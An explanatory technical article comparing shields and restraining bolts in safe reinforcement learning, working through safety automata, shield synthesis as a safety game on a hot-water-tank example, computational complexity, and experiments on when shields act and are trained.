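# Shields and restraining bolts: blocking unsafe actions or rewarding compliance in reinforcement learning

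## What do shields and reward-based restraint do with a safety rule?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which its designer has defined, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Often the designer also knows a rule that the agent must follow whatever the reward, such as not letting a robot hit anyone or a tank overflow. A *shield* enforces the rule at runtime by letting only actions that pass a safety check reach the environment. A *restraining bolt* leaves every action available and gives the agent extra reward for complying. Both can start from the same written rule and the same small state machine for tracking it, which makes them easy to compare.

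### The learning agent

At each discrete step t, the agent observes the current state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a reward rₜ₊₁. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). The agent does not know P or R at first and learns about them only by acting. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

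A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. A discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the usual learning algorithms don't use memory, but an agent may need memory to follow a safety rule.

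The agent has to explore, which means trying actions to learn their value. When it exploits, it takes the action that has looked best so far. A common method, ε-greedy, exploits most of the time and picks a random action with a small probability ε. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025), a review of the field, gives exploration as one reason why plain reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee. Penalizing unsafe actions helps, but the agent learns about the penalty by taking those actions. Even after training, when the agent only exploits, an action it rates highest could still be unsafe.

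### What makes a rule a safety specification

A safety specification is a rule whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If a trace (the whole sequence of observations and actions) breaks the rule, some finite opening part of it already does, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use the standard name for this opening part, a bad prefix. "The drone never collides" is a safety specification. So is "every request gets an answer within five time units", because a sixth unit without an answer breaks the rule. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety specification, because the drone may still arrive after any finite number of steps. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a liveness property.

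Some safety rules concern only the present moment, while others concern history. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis* for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. A shield is a small component attached to the design that corrects its output when, and only when, the output would break one of a few critical rules. Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A truth table can express these two rules because they depend only on the current input and output. But the lights must also both be red before green passes from one road to the other. A truth table can't express this rule, because whether the farm road may have green depends on what the lights showed a moment earlier. Bloem and colleagues therefore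 express the rules as an automaton with three working states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state.

A machine of this sort is a safety automaton. It has finitely many states, one of them the starting state, and a transition table that fixes the next state for each observation and action it reads. Some of its states count as safe, and a trace satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton never leaves them. (Goodall and Belardinelli mark their automaton the other way round. It "accepts" bad prefixes, so that an accepting state there means a violation.)

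Designers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) rather than drawing such a machine by hand. LTL adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step from now on, X p means that p holds at the next step, F p means that p holds eventually, and p U q means that p holds until q does. Known algorithms check whether an LTL formula expresses a safety specification and, if it does, translate it into a safety automaton. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) note in *Pure-Past Action Masking* that the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

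LTL formulas describe infinite sequences. LTLf has the same grammar but describes finite sequences, such as one episode of a game. At the last step of a finite sequence, "p holds at the next step" is false because there is no next step. Besides safety rules, LTLf can express duties that must be complete by the end of an episode. Restraining bolts use both LTLf and LDLf, a more expressive extension that adds regular expressions.

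### The hot water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended shields from hardware to learning agents. In one of its examples, which other authors have since reused, an agent controls the inlet valve of a hot-water tank that holds at most 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, whatever the agent does. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on how full the tank is, in a way the designer does not know. The agent opens or closes the valve each second and has to learn to save energy.

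The safety rule, by contrast, is known from the start. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Whenever the valve switches, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. In LTL:

```
  G(level > 0)  ∧  G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

Under the second line, a valve that is open at one step and closed at the next must stay closed for two more steps, three in all. The third line is the same rule with "open" and "closed" swapped.

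The automaton can check the limits on the level without memory. Any reading outside them sends it to its error state, and any reading inside them changes nothing. For the valve rule, it has to remember the valve's current setting and how many more seconds the valve must stay there. Once the first command has set the valve, six states are enough, plus an error state that the automaton cannot leave.

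| Current state | Next command "open" | Next command "close" |
|---|---|---|
| Open, free to switch | Open, free | Closed, 2 to go |
| Closed, 2 to go | Error | Closed, 1 to go |
| Closed, 1 to go | Error | Closed, free |
| Closed, free to switch | Open, 2 to go | Closed, free |
| Open, 2 to go | Open, 1 to go | Error |
| Open, 1 to go | Open, free | Error |

Suppose the valve is open and free to switch, and the agent issues the commands close, close, open. The automaton moves to "closed, 2 to go", then to "closed, 1 to go", and then to the error state, because the valve opened one second too early. A third "close" before the "open" would have satisfied the rule.

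The automaton detects a violation only when it happens. If the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is free to switch, opening the valve breaks no rule at that second. But the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and at 2 litres a second with no outflow, the tank would reach 101 litres, breaking the rule. To predict this, a shield needs some model of how water behaves in the tank, which the safety rule doesn't contain.

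### Why the agent needs the automaton's state

Suppose the tank contains 50 litres and the valve is closed. The agent may open the valve if it closed ten seconds ago, but not if it closed one second ago. An agent that observes only the level and the valve's position can't tell these cases apart, so a policy without memory must treat them alike. Such a policy could still keep the rule by being cautious, for instance by opening the valve only when the tank is nearly empty and closing it only when the tank is nearly full, but it could not use its freedom to switch the valve as soon as the three seconds are up. Goodall and Belardinelli argue more generally that, for rules more complex than simple invariants, memoryless policies may miss the required level of safety or reach it only with needless loss of reward.

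The standard solution is to include the memory in the state by using a product state (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the automaton. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability as before, and the automaton moves from q to the q′ given by its transition table. The result is an ordinary MDP, because q records everything about the past that the rule depends on. An ordinary algorithm can therefore learn on it, and the policy needs no memory of its own.

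Combining the automaton with the environment solves the problem but increases the number of states. If the tank reports its level in whole litres, the 99 permissible levels and six valve states give 594 product states. Nobody has to list them all, because the automaton runs alongside the environment during training and its current state is added to the agent's observation as a feature.

### One automaton, two uses

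In the product state "50 litres; closed, 2 to go", a shield looks up which commands keep the automaton out of unsafe states and finds only "close". It either removes "open" from the agent's options or, if the agent has already chosen "open", sends "close" to the valve instead. This prevents the valve from opening early even if the agent has just begun training or is badly designed. Alshiekh and colleagues released this scheme as a preprint in 2017 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2018.

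The restraining bolt followed within a year or so, in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), a 2018 preprint published at the planning conference ICAPS the next year. The name comes from a device in *Star Wars* that restricts what a droid can do. The version for learning agents doesn't block any actions, so a shield is closer to the film's device. The bolt runs the automaton, passes its state to the agent, and adds a reward when the history so far satisfies the rule. The agent can still choose "open", but it can now expect less reward for doing so.

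How strongly a restraining bolt discourages breaking a rule depends on the size of its reward relative to the agent's ordinary rewards. Suppose that opening a valve too early would gain the agent 3 units through lower energy consumption but lose it 10 units of the bolt's reward. An agent that has learned well will wait. If the gain were 12 units, the same agent would open the valve early without any malfunction, because breaking the rule would be the optimal policy. The designer of a bolt therefore has to know at least the order of magnitude of the agent's ordinary rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee compliance during or after training.

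In return, the bolt needs no model of the environment, and its rule can use features that the agent doesn't observe. De Giacomo and colleagues imagine a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot knows where the items and the people are. The bolt tracks who each guest is, how old they are and what they have received, and it rewards the robot for serving exactly one drink and one snack to everyone and no alcohol to minors. "No alcohol to minors" is a safety specification, but "serve everyone", with no deadline, is a task to complete, which an agent could neglect forever without producing a bad prefix.

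A restraining bolt also depends more than a shield on the agent seeing the product state. If the automaton's state is hidden from the agent, a shield that corrects chosen actions still works, and Alshiekh and colleagues observe that the agent need not even know of the shield. A bolt becomes less effective, because the same action in the same observed state would sometimes earn the extra reward and sometimes not, and the agent could not tell when.

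### Three families of safe reinforcement learning

Könighofer and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning methods into three groups: shaping the reward to encourage safe actions, adding a separate cost function and constraining it, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime. Restraining bolts fall under reward shaping, and shields fall under blocking.

A cost constraint keeps safety separate from the reward. The agent maximises its return subject to a limit on the expected total cost, which is called a constrained MDP. For the tank, one might assign a cost of 1 to each overflow and set the limit at 0.01 per episode. A policy that overflows the tank once in every hundred episodes satisfies this constraint. Goodall and Belardinelli consider such constraints often inappropriate where safety is critical, because they hold only in expectation. They make one distinction where the review makes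 two, separating methods that put safety into the learning objective from methods that modify the agent's actions from outside. Their distinction is more useful for a rule that must never be broken, because bolts and cost constraints both work through what the agent learns and so cannot prevent violations before the agent has learned to avoid them.

That advantage has not made shields common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents shielding as a canonical idea, but in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report that reinforcement learning research has made little use of it. They attribute this partly to software, because the only tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments ran mainly from the command line, while most experimenters work in Python. Their library lets experimenters compute shields from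 Python. The other obstacle is harder to remove, because someone still has to write a model of the environment, usually in a specialised language that many reinforcement learning practitioners have never learned.

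## How is a shield computed from a rule and a model?

A safety automaton detects a violation only when it happens, so a shield also needs a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm combines the rule with such a model, treats the result as a game against the environment, and finds every situation from which the agent can keep the rule forever. The algorithm runs once, before training begins, and the shield then allows only the actions that keep the agent in those situations.

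### Multiplying the rule by the model

The model, called an environment abstraction, is coarse and finite, and it includes every safety-relevant behaviour possible in the real environment. It contains no probabilities or rewards and can ignore most of the environment's state. An observer function f maps each state s of the MDP to a label f(s), which keeps only what matters for safety. For the tank, the label could be the water level in whole litres, and the designer can leave out the heater.

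Alshiekh and colleagues write the abstraction as a second safety automaton. It reads the same labels and actions as the rule's automaton, but enters its error state when something happens that the model excludes, rather than something that the rule forbids. If the valve is closed at 50 litres and the next reading is 60, the agent has broken no rule, but the abstraction was wrong about the tank.

The first step of the synthesis runs the two automata side by side. Let q be the state of the rule's automaton and m the state of the abstraction. The pair g = (q, m) is a state of the product, and each label l and action a moves both halves at once:

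```
δ(g, l, a) = ( δ_rule(q, l, a), δ_model(m, l, a) )
```

The agent later learns on a different product, which pairs the rule's automaton with the real environment. The shield's product uses only an abstraction of that environment, so the designer can compute the shield without knowing the real probabilities.

### The product as a game

A safety game is an infinite two-player game between the agent and the environment, which the agent wins if play visits only safe states. In each round, the environment presents a label, then the agent chooses an action, and the two together determine the next product state. (In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* the agent moves first, which changes only where a round begins.) The game treats the environment as an opponent, even if it is something like a water tank that has no goals, because a strategy that succeeds against the worst possible behaviour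 succeeds against any other.

A product state counts as safe if the rule is unbroken or if the abstraction is in its error state. The agent can therefore break the rule and still win, provided that the model has failed first. This condition is needed because the environment player may present any label. For example, it could answer a closed valve at 50 litres with a reading of 100. If that counted as a loss for the agent, the agent would lose from every state and no shield would exist. Awarding the agent the win whenever the abstraction is contradicted ensures that only behaviour the model permits affects the result.

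Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the states in which the abstraction has been contradicted into a single "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. Every action is allowed there, so if the real tank ever does something the abstraction excludes, the shield no longer blocks any action.

### Working backwards

The winning region W is the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The standard way to find it is to compute the losing states and take what remains. The computation starts with the unsafe states, in which the rule is broken and the abstraction still holds. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the play into a state already on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing:

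```
D₀   = all unsafe states
Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ, plus every state g for which some label l exists
       such that δ(g, l, a) is in Dₖ for every action a
```

The computation always ends, because there are finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one to the list. The environment can force a violation within k steps from any state that enters the list in round k. If a state never enters the list, then for every label the agent has an answer that leads to another state outside the list, and it can keep doing this forever.

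With W known, the set of allowed actions follows from one formula:

```
allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }
```

At runtime the shield tracks g, reads the label l, and allows each action whose successor lies in the winning region. The formula checks only one step ahead, but it can prevent violations many steps away because the backward computation has already accounted for the later steps. A shield that corrects chosen actions uses the same winning region and differs only in its output.

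### Solving the tank by hand

Suppose a gauge shows the level of the hot water tank in whole litres, rounded down. At the tank's flow rates, the reading rises by 0, 1 or 2 each second while the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 while it is closed. Apart from the error states, the game has the 594 product states counted earlier. Letting the agent move first is easiest here. A state is then losing if every available command could lead to a violation or to a state already marked as losing.

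The first round marks the states in which every command could break the rule within a second. This happens only when the agent has to keep the valve's current setting, since an agent that is free to switch can close the valve at 99 litres and open it at 1 litre. If the valve must stay closed and the tank holds 1 litre, the tank may be empty a second later. If the valve must stay open at 98 or 99 litres, the level may reach 100. Each of these three cases occurs with either one or two seconds left before the agent can switch, so the first round marks six states.

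The second round marks three more states as losing. With the valve closed, two seconds to go and 2 litres in the tank, the only legal command may lead to 1 litre with one second to go, a state already marked as losing. The states with the valve open, two seconds to go and 96 or 97 litres are losing for the same reason. The third round marks no new states, so the computation stops with 9 losing states and 585 winning ones. The allowed set is as follows.

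| Valve state | Winning levels | "Open" allowed | "Close" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, free to switch | 1 to 99 | up to 97 | from 4 |
| Closed, 2 to go | 3 to 99 | never | from 3 |
| Closed, 1 to go | 2 to 99 | never | from 2 |
| Closed, free to switch | 1 to 99 | up to 93 | from 2 |
| Open, 2 to go | 1 to 95 | up to 95 | never |
| Open, 1 to go | 1 to 97 | up to 97 | never |

The agent may open a closed valve when the tank holds at most 93 litres. In the worst case the level then rises to 95, 97 and 99, and at 99 the agent may close the valve again. Opening at 94 litres is blocked because the level could rise to 96, 98 and 100. The agent may close an open valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres, from which the level could fall to 3, 2 and 1. Closing at 3 litres could also be safe if nobody draws water for one of the three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss a similar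 case and explain that the shield must still block the command, because it must account for every development that the abstraction permits.

The limits for keeping a setting are looser. An agent that is free to switch may leave the valve open up to 97 litres, since the level reaches at most 99 before the agent can close the valve. It may leave the valve closed at 2 litres or more. These two limits are derived here from the same flow rates. Alshiekh and colleagues mention only 93 and 4, which agree with the hand calculation and apply only to switching. An agent that opens the valve at 93 litres may have 95 litres in the tank a second later. If the shield forbade "open" above 93 in all circumstances, the agent could neither keep the valve open nor, because of the three-second rule, close it.

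The game that Alshiekh and colleagues built for the tank has 602 states after they merge all states where the rule is broken into one error state and all states where the model is contradicted into the paradise state. (Their formula for the broken-rule states describes the states where the rule is intact, evidently a slip.) The other 600 would fit six valve states times 100 abstraction states, one more than the 99 levels used above. They also found that most states are winning and a few are losing.

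### Proofs of correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule if the abstraction is right, and that the shield always leaves it at least one action. Both proofs follow the play step by step and assume that it starts in the winning region. A tank that starts with 98 litres and a valve that has just opened is outside that region, so no shield can make it safe.

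At least one action leads from a winning state back into the winning region, whatever label the environment presents. Otherwise the environment could force a violation by presenting a label that left no such action, and the backward computation would have marked the state as losing. The shield therefore always has an action to allow. It allows only actions that lead to winning states, so the play never leaves the winning region. Within that region, the rule can be broken only if the abstraction has failed. This argument assumes only that the agent takes allowed actions, so it holds from the first training step onward.

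Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action, any shield that guarantees the rule under the same abstraction must block it too. Correctness alone is not enough, because a controller that always opened the valve below 50 litres and closed it above 50, as soon as the three seconds were up, would keep the rule but leave the agent nothing to decide.

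The proof takes a blocked action and constructs an environment in which allowing it would be dangerous. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could afterwards force a violation with moves that the abstraction permits. Because the rule is a safety specification, this violation comes after finitely many steps. The constructed environment is an MDP in which every move permitted by the abstraction is equally likely. It is consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, so it could be the real environment. In this MDP, the moves that lead to the violation have a probability above zero whatever the agent does next. A shield that allowed the action could therefore not guarantee the rule.

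If the agent closes the valve at 3 litres in the whole-litre tank, the tank runs dry when the level falls in each of the next three seconds. With two equally likely moves per second, this has probability 1/8. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank overflows when the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row, which has probability 1/27. The real tank may be far less likely to do either, but the abstraction contains no probabilities, so this kind of shield treats rare and common dangers alike.

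What counts as "as little as possible" therefore depends on the abstraction, and a more precise abstraction can give the agent more freedom. With exact measurements, opening the valve is safe at any level below 94 litres, because at most 6 litres can flow in before the valve may close. If the designer learned that the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, at most 4.5 litres could flow in, and the limit would rise to 95.5 litres. The original shield would still be correct, but it would block the agent from opening the valve between 94 and 95.5 litres, even though doing so is safe.

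### How much computation a shield takes

Two papers differ on how the computation grows with the length of the rule. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a 2023 workshop paper by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, describes the shield as single exponential in the size of the safety formula. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, published a year later by Varricchione and colleagues, gives a synthesis time that is double exponential in the formula and linear in the size of the abstracted MDP. For a formula of length n, single exponential means roughly 2ⁿ, and double exponential means 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. The 2024 result is correct for the worst case of the construction described above.

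The two exponentials come from two stages of the translation. An LTL formula first becomes a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input and can be exponentially larger than the formula. A shield needs a deterministic automaton, because it must track which state the rule is in at each moment. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) explain in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* that treating each set of nondeterministic states as a single new state produces a deterministic automaton. N states have 2ᴺ subsets, which adds the second exponential. Kupferman and Vardi avoid this stage for most natural safety rules, but their purpose is to verify a finished system, for which a nondeterministic automaton is enough.

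The second exponential is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose that an agent sees a series of n-bit codes and may later submit its own, which must differ from all of them. An LTL formula of length polynomial in n can state this by comparing the codes bit by bit. A nondeterministic automaton that detects violations needs to store only one earlier code on each run, which takes about 2ⁿ states. A deterministic automaton must store the whole set of codes seen so far. With 5-bit codes, there are 32 codes and 2³² possible sets, more than four billion. A shield that blocks no more than necessary must also distinguish these sets, so the growth affects the shield's size as well as the time needed to compute it.

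The single exponential does hold in two narrower cases. One is when a program stores the automaton in symbolic form, describing its states through yes/no variables instead of listing them. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) gives a deterministic automaton whose symbolic form has single exponential size. With 2ⁿ variables it can represent double exponentially many states, and the worst-case cost of this part of the synthesis remains double exponential. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) also stores the game symbolically, as binary decision diagrams, a compact encoding of large sets, because a list of its states can become too long to handle.

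The other case is a rule of the form "always ψ", where ψ contains no temporal operator except "next". *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2021) shows that single exponential time is enough to decide whether an agent can keep such a rule whatever the environment does. The tank's rule has this form. Its automaton has to remember at most the last three commands, and there are 2³ = 8 sequences of three commands. Two of them, open-close-open and close-open-close, already break the rule, and the other six are the valve states.

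Arteche and Hermo also claimed in 2021 that single exponential time suffices for every formula in Safety LTL, a standard fragment of LTL for safety rules. They have since withdrawn this claim, and report in *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL* (2024) that both their proof and a later proof of the opposite answer were incorrect, so the question is open. It concerns only the time needed to decide whether the agent can keep the rule, so a faster method would not make the shield in the example of the codes any smaller.

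Once the automaton exists, computing the shield takes time linear in the size of the game. The program can keep a count of the actions not yet ruled out for each state and label, so it follows each transition backwards only once. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second on a desktop computer, and their shields for a simulated car and two small grid worlds took between 0.6 and 2 seconds.

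Even with an abstract model, the game can be very large. If a rule only restricts what may be true at each moment, its automaton has a single safe state, and the size of the game depends almost entirely on the model. Models grow quickly when they include several interacting parts. Two tanks that share a supply pipe need a joint shield, and together they have 594², or about 353,000, product states. Three have about 210 million. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods handle environments with billions of states but warns that real applications may need far more.

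## Should a shield act before or after the agent chooses?

The synthesis algorithm gives the designer a set of allowed actions for each situation. A preemptive shield sends this set to the agent, which chooses from it. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any choice outside the set. Both enforce the rule equally well, because only allowed actions reach the environment. They differ in what the agent learns and in which agents can use them.

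### One time step through each shield

Suppose the hot water tank contains 95 litres and the valve is closed and free to switch. The water level is too high to open the valve safely.

A preemptive shield reads the label "95 litres", for which it allows only "close", and sends the agent a list containing that one action. The agent observes the shield's current state and the tank's full state, including anything the abstraction leaves out, and picks "close". The environment executes the command and returns a reward and the next state, perhaps with 94 litres in the tank. The shield then uses the label and the chosen action to update its own state.

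With a post-posed shield, the agent receives no list and might choose "open". The shield finds that this would leave the winning region W and sends "close" to the valve instead. The environment returns the reward for closing, and the agent learns which action the shield executed. The shield then updates its state with "close", because that is what happened in the tank. In the notation used for the safety game, its output is:

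```
output(g, l, a) = a     if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W
                  a′    otherwise, for some fixed a′ with δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W
```

The tank has only two commands, so there is only one possible substitute. When several safe actions are available, the designer must choose which one the shield uses. Alshiekh and colleagues accept any of them, as long as the choice stays fixed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey with its own experiments, describes other options. The shield can draw a safe action at random, hand control to a fail-safe controller, or execute the safe action closest to the agent's choice (action projection). Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which exists for accelerations and steering angles but may not exist for a list of unrelated commands.

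### What an overridden action should earn

The agent can learn about the executed action from its reward as usual. The overridden action is harder to judge because it was never executed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe giving it either a negative reward or the reward that the substitute action earned.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm used in several of the experiments, illustrates the difference. The agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After each step, it moves this value towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose closing the valve at 95 litres earns a reward of 2, the best next action is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. The target for "close" is then 2 + 9 = 11. If "open" receives the same reward, its target is also 11, and the agent has no reason to prefer either command. If "open" instead receives a punishment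 of −5, its target is −5 + 9 = 4, and the agent learns to choose "close".

An agent that receives the substitute action's reward when the shield overrides an unsafe choice never learns to avoid unsafe actions, and its best policy may include them. This is harmless as long as the shield keeps replacing them with safe ones. Punishing the agent for unsafe choices teaches it which ones are unsafe without any being carried out, but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training in both cases.

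A fixed punishment can also be too small. If closing the valve earned −8, the target for "close" would be 1, while the target for "open", with its punishment of −5, would be 4. The agent would keep choosing "open" and overestimate the value of having 95 litres in the tank. Subtracting a penalty from the substitute's reward avoids this problem, because the overridden action then always scores lower than the substitute. The penalty doesn't reduce the best return the agent can achieve, since the agent can avoid it by choosing the substitute itself.

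Experiments have produced mixed results on whether penalties help learning. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit two regions of a small grid world while avoiding a moving opponent, and every shielded agent with penalties settled on a suboptimal path. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising each intervention improved training on two balancing tasks, one with an inverted pendulum and one with a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). In a balancing task, the states the agent should reach are also among the safest, so a penalty that pushes the agent away from danger also pushes it towards its goal.

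The agent can also ignore the overridden action and learn only from the executed one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action, because a post-posed shield can otherwise break the link between actions and their rewards. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this approach better suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. On-policy algorithms assume the current policy produced the data, and a substituted action violates that assumption.

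### Ranked lists of actions

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, it may pick a substitute that the agent rates poorly. To reduce this interference, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses an action itself only if none of them is safe.

Suppose a robot that can move in four directions stands in a corner, with walls to the north and east. If it submits only "north", the shield might send it west even though it prefers south. If it submits "north, east, south", the shield rejects the first two and sends it south. If the robot ranked every available action, the shield would always select its highest-ranked safe action. An agent that is exploiting would pick the same action from a preemptive shield's list.

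Rankings also let the agent learn more from each step. In the corner, it can update its value for south and, using either form of credit, its values for north and east. If all k actions on a list are unsafe, the agent can make k + 1 updates, one for each rejected action and one for the substitute. In the grid world with the moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues compared lists of one and three actions, with and without penalties. Only the agent with three-action lists and no penalties found the optimal path.

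### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy on any ordinary MDP. They keep this property behind a shield if the shield and the environment together form an MDP. The states of this combined MDP are pairs (s, g), where s is the environment's state and g is the shield's. For a post-posed shield, let σ(s, g, a) be the action it executes when the agent chooses a. The transition probabilities are then:

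```
preemptive:   P′((s, g), a, (s′, g′)) = P(s, a, s′)             for allowed a only
post-posed:   P′((s, g), a, (s′, g′)) = P(s, σ(s, g, a), s′)    for every a
```

The shield's current state g, the label of s and the executed action determine the shield's next state g′. A preemptive shield removes some actions in some states, but each remaining action works as before. With a post-posed shield, the agent keeps all its actions, but "open" at 95 litres has the same effect as "close". The result is an ordinary MDP in both cases.

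The argument for post-posed shields also requires the substitution rule to stay the same over time. The rule may depend on s, g and the agent's ranking, and it may be random if its probabilities are constant. Suppose a car's shield replaces unsafe acceleration with braking during the first half of training and with a lane change during the second. The same choice in the same state then has different consequences in each half, so no fixed P′ can describe it, and what the agent learned in the first half no longer applies. The shield could instead flip a fair coin between braking and changing lanes throughout training, because the probabilities would stay constant. A human supervisor who picks the substitutes might break this requirement, because people change their habits.

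If learning converges, the agent reaches the best policy the shield allows, which may earn less reward than the best unsafe policy. Whether it converges still depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning with a table of values converges under standard conditions, such as repeatedly trying every action in every state. Learning with deep neural networks generally has no such guarantee, with or without a shield.

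Convergence also depends on the agent observing g, with one exception that Alshiekh and colleagues identify. If the rule only restricts what may be true at each moment, and the latest label determines the abstraction's state, the shield needs no memory and the agent can learn from s alone.

### Which agents can use which shield

A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that two popular algorithms, deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO), have "masked" versions that accept such a list. Masked deep Q-learning picks the highest-valued allowed action, and masked PPO gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. A preemptive shield is usually simpler for an agent that is still learning and has a modest number of actions, because the shield never overrides an action and so there is no need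 to decide which action gets credit for the result. If an algorithm has no masked version, using a preemptive shield requires changing the algorithm.

A preemptive shield's guarantee also depends on the agent choosing from the list. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, point out that a post-posed shield can treat the agent as a black box. It therefore works with an agent whose policy no longer changes after training, and with one that has no information about the shield. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent learned to steer a submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* from screen images alone. The shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. It made the submarine surface before the oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen.

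The rule holds for such an agent, but the convergence argument doesn't apply if the shield has memory that the agent cannot observe. For example, if the agent cannot tell when the tank's valve last switched, "open" will sometimes work and sometimes do nothing in states that look the same to the agent.

Continuous actions make preemptive shields harder to use, because a shield cannot list every safe steering angle, for example. Krasowski and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first formulation of masking for continuous actions. A post-posed shield only has to check the chosen action and have a safe alternative ready. When there is too little time to compute the full set of safe actions at each step, Krasowski and colleagues consider a fail-safe controller the only feasible source of alternatives.

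In real-time systems, doing nothing can also break a rule. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues use the example of a light that, once off, must blink at least once every three time units. Their preemptive shield lists "wait" as an allowed action until the deadline arrives. Their post-posed shield takes over at the last moment if the system has not acted. The system's internal clock, which the shield cannot read, may then differ from the shield's. The shield therefore has to track several hypotheses about the system's state and return control only when all those still consistent with the system's behaviour agree. An agent that bases each decision only on a fresh observation of the full state does not have this problem.

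### Training with the shield or adding it later

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared agents trained with a shield to agents given one only after training. They call these pre-shielding and post-shielding, so their terms also describe when the shield is active. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, like a ball that falls and bounces. The experiments used five simulated systems: a random walk with a deadline, a ball that the agent had to keep bouncing, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump.

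For each system, Brorholt and colleagues trained some agents without a shield, using a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for safety violations. They evaluated these agents both without a shield and with one added after training. Other agents trained with the shield in place and chose only from safe actions. They repeated training and evaluation ten times, used 1,000 simulated runs per evaluation, and excluded the penalties from the final cost.

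Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety. Among the shielded agents, those trained with the shield did better than those given it after training. Brorholt and colleagues give exact figures for the car, which had to follow the one in front as closely as possible without hitting it, using agents trained for 12,000 episodes and a penalty of 10 for the unshielded ones. They also tried several ways for a shield added after training to choose among safe substitute actions.

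| When the shield was active | How it chose a substitute | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training only | At random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training only | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training only | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training only | By the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training as well | Not applicable | 6,912 | Not applicable |

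The agent that trained with the shield had a cost 39% below that of the random-substitute version and 36% below that of the best late shield. Choosing substitutes to minimise cost saved only about 5% and led to 29% more interventions. Following the agent's own preferences cost about 1% more than choosing at random. (The published table gives this change as a decrease, evidently a sign error.)

Brorholt and colleagues attribute the worse results of late shielding to a conflict between the policy and the shield. An agent that trains without a shield may learn a strategy that relies on unsafe actions, such as following so closely that it could not stop in time. When a shield later forces it to brake, the rest of its strategy no longer fits the situation. This could also explain why the agent's preferences helped so little in choosing substitutes, since it had learned them without a shield. An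 agent that trains with the shield learns the best strategy it can within the shield's limits. With the bouncing ball, this strategy was also simpler and took less time to learn, because the agent did not explore unsafe states.

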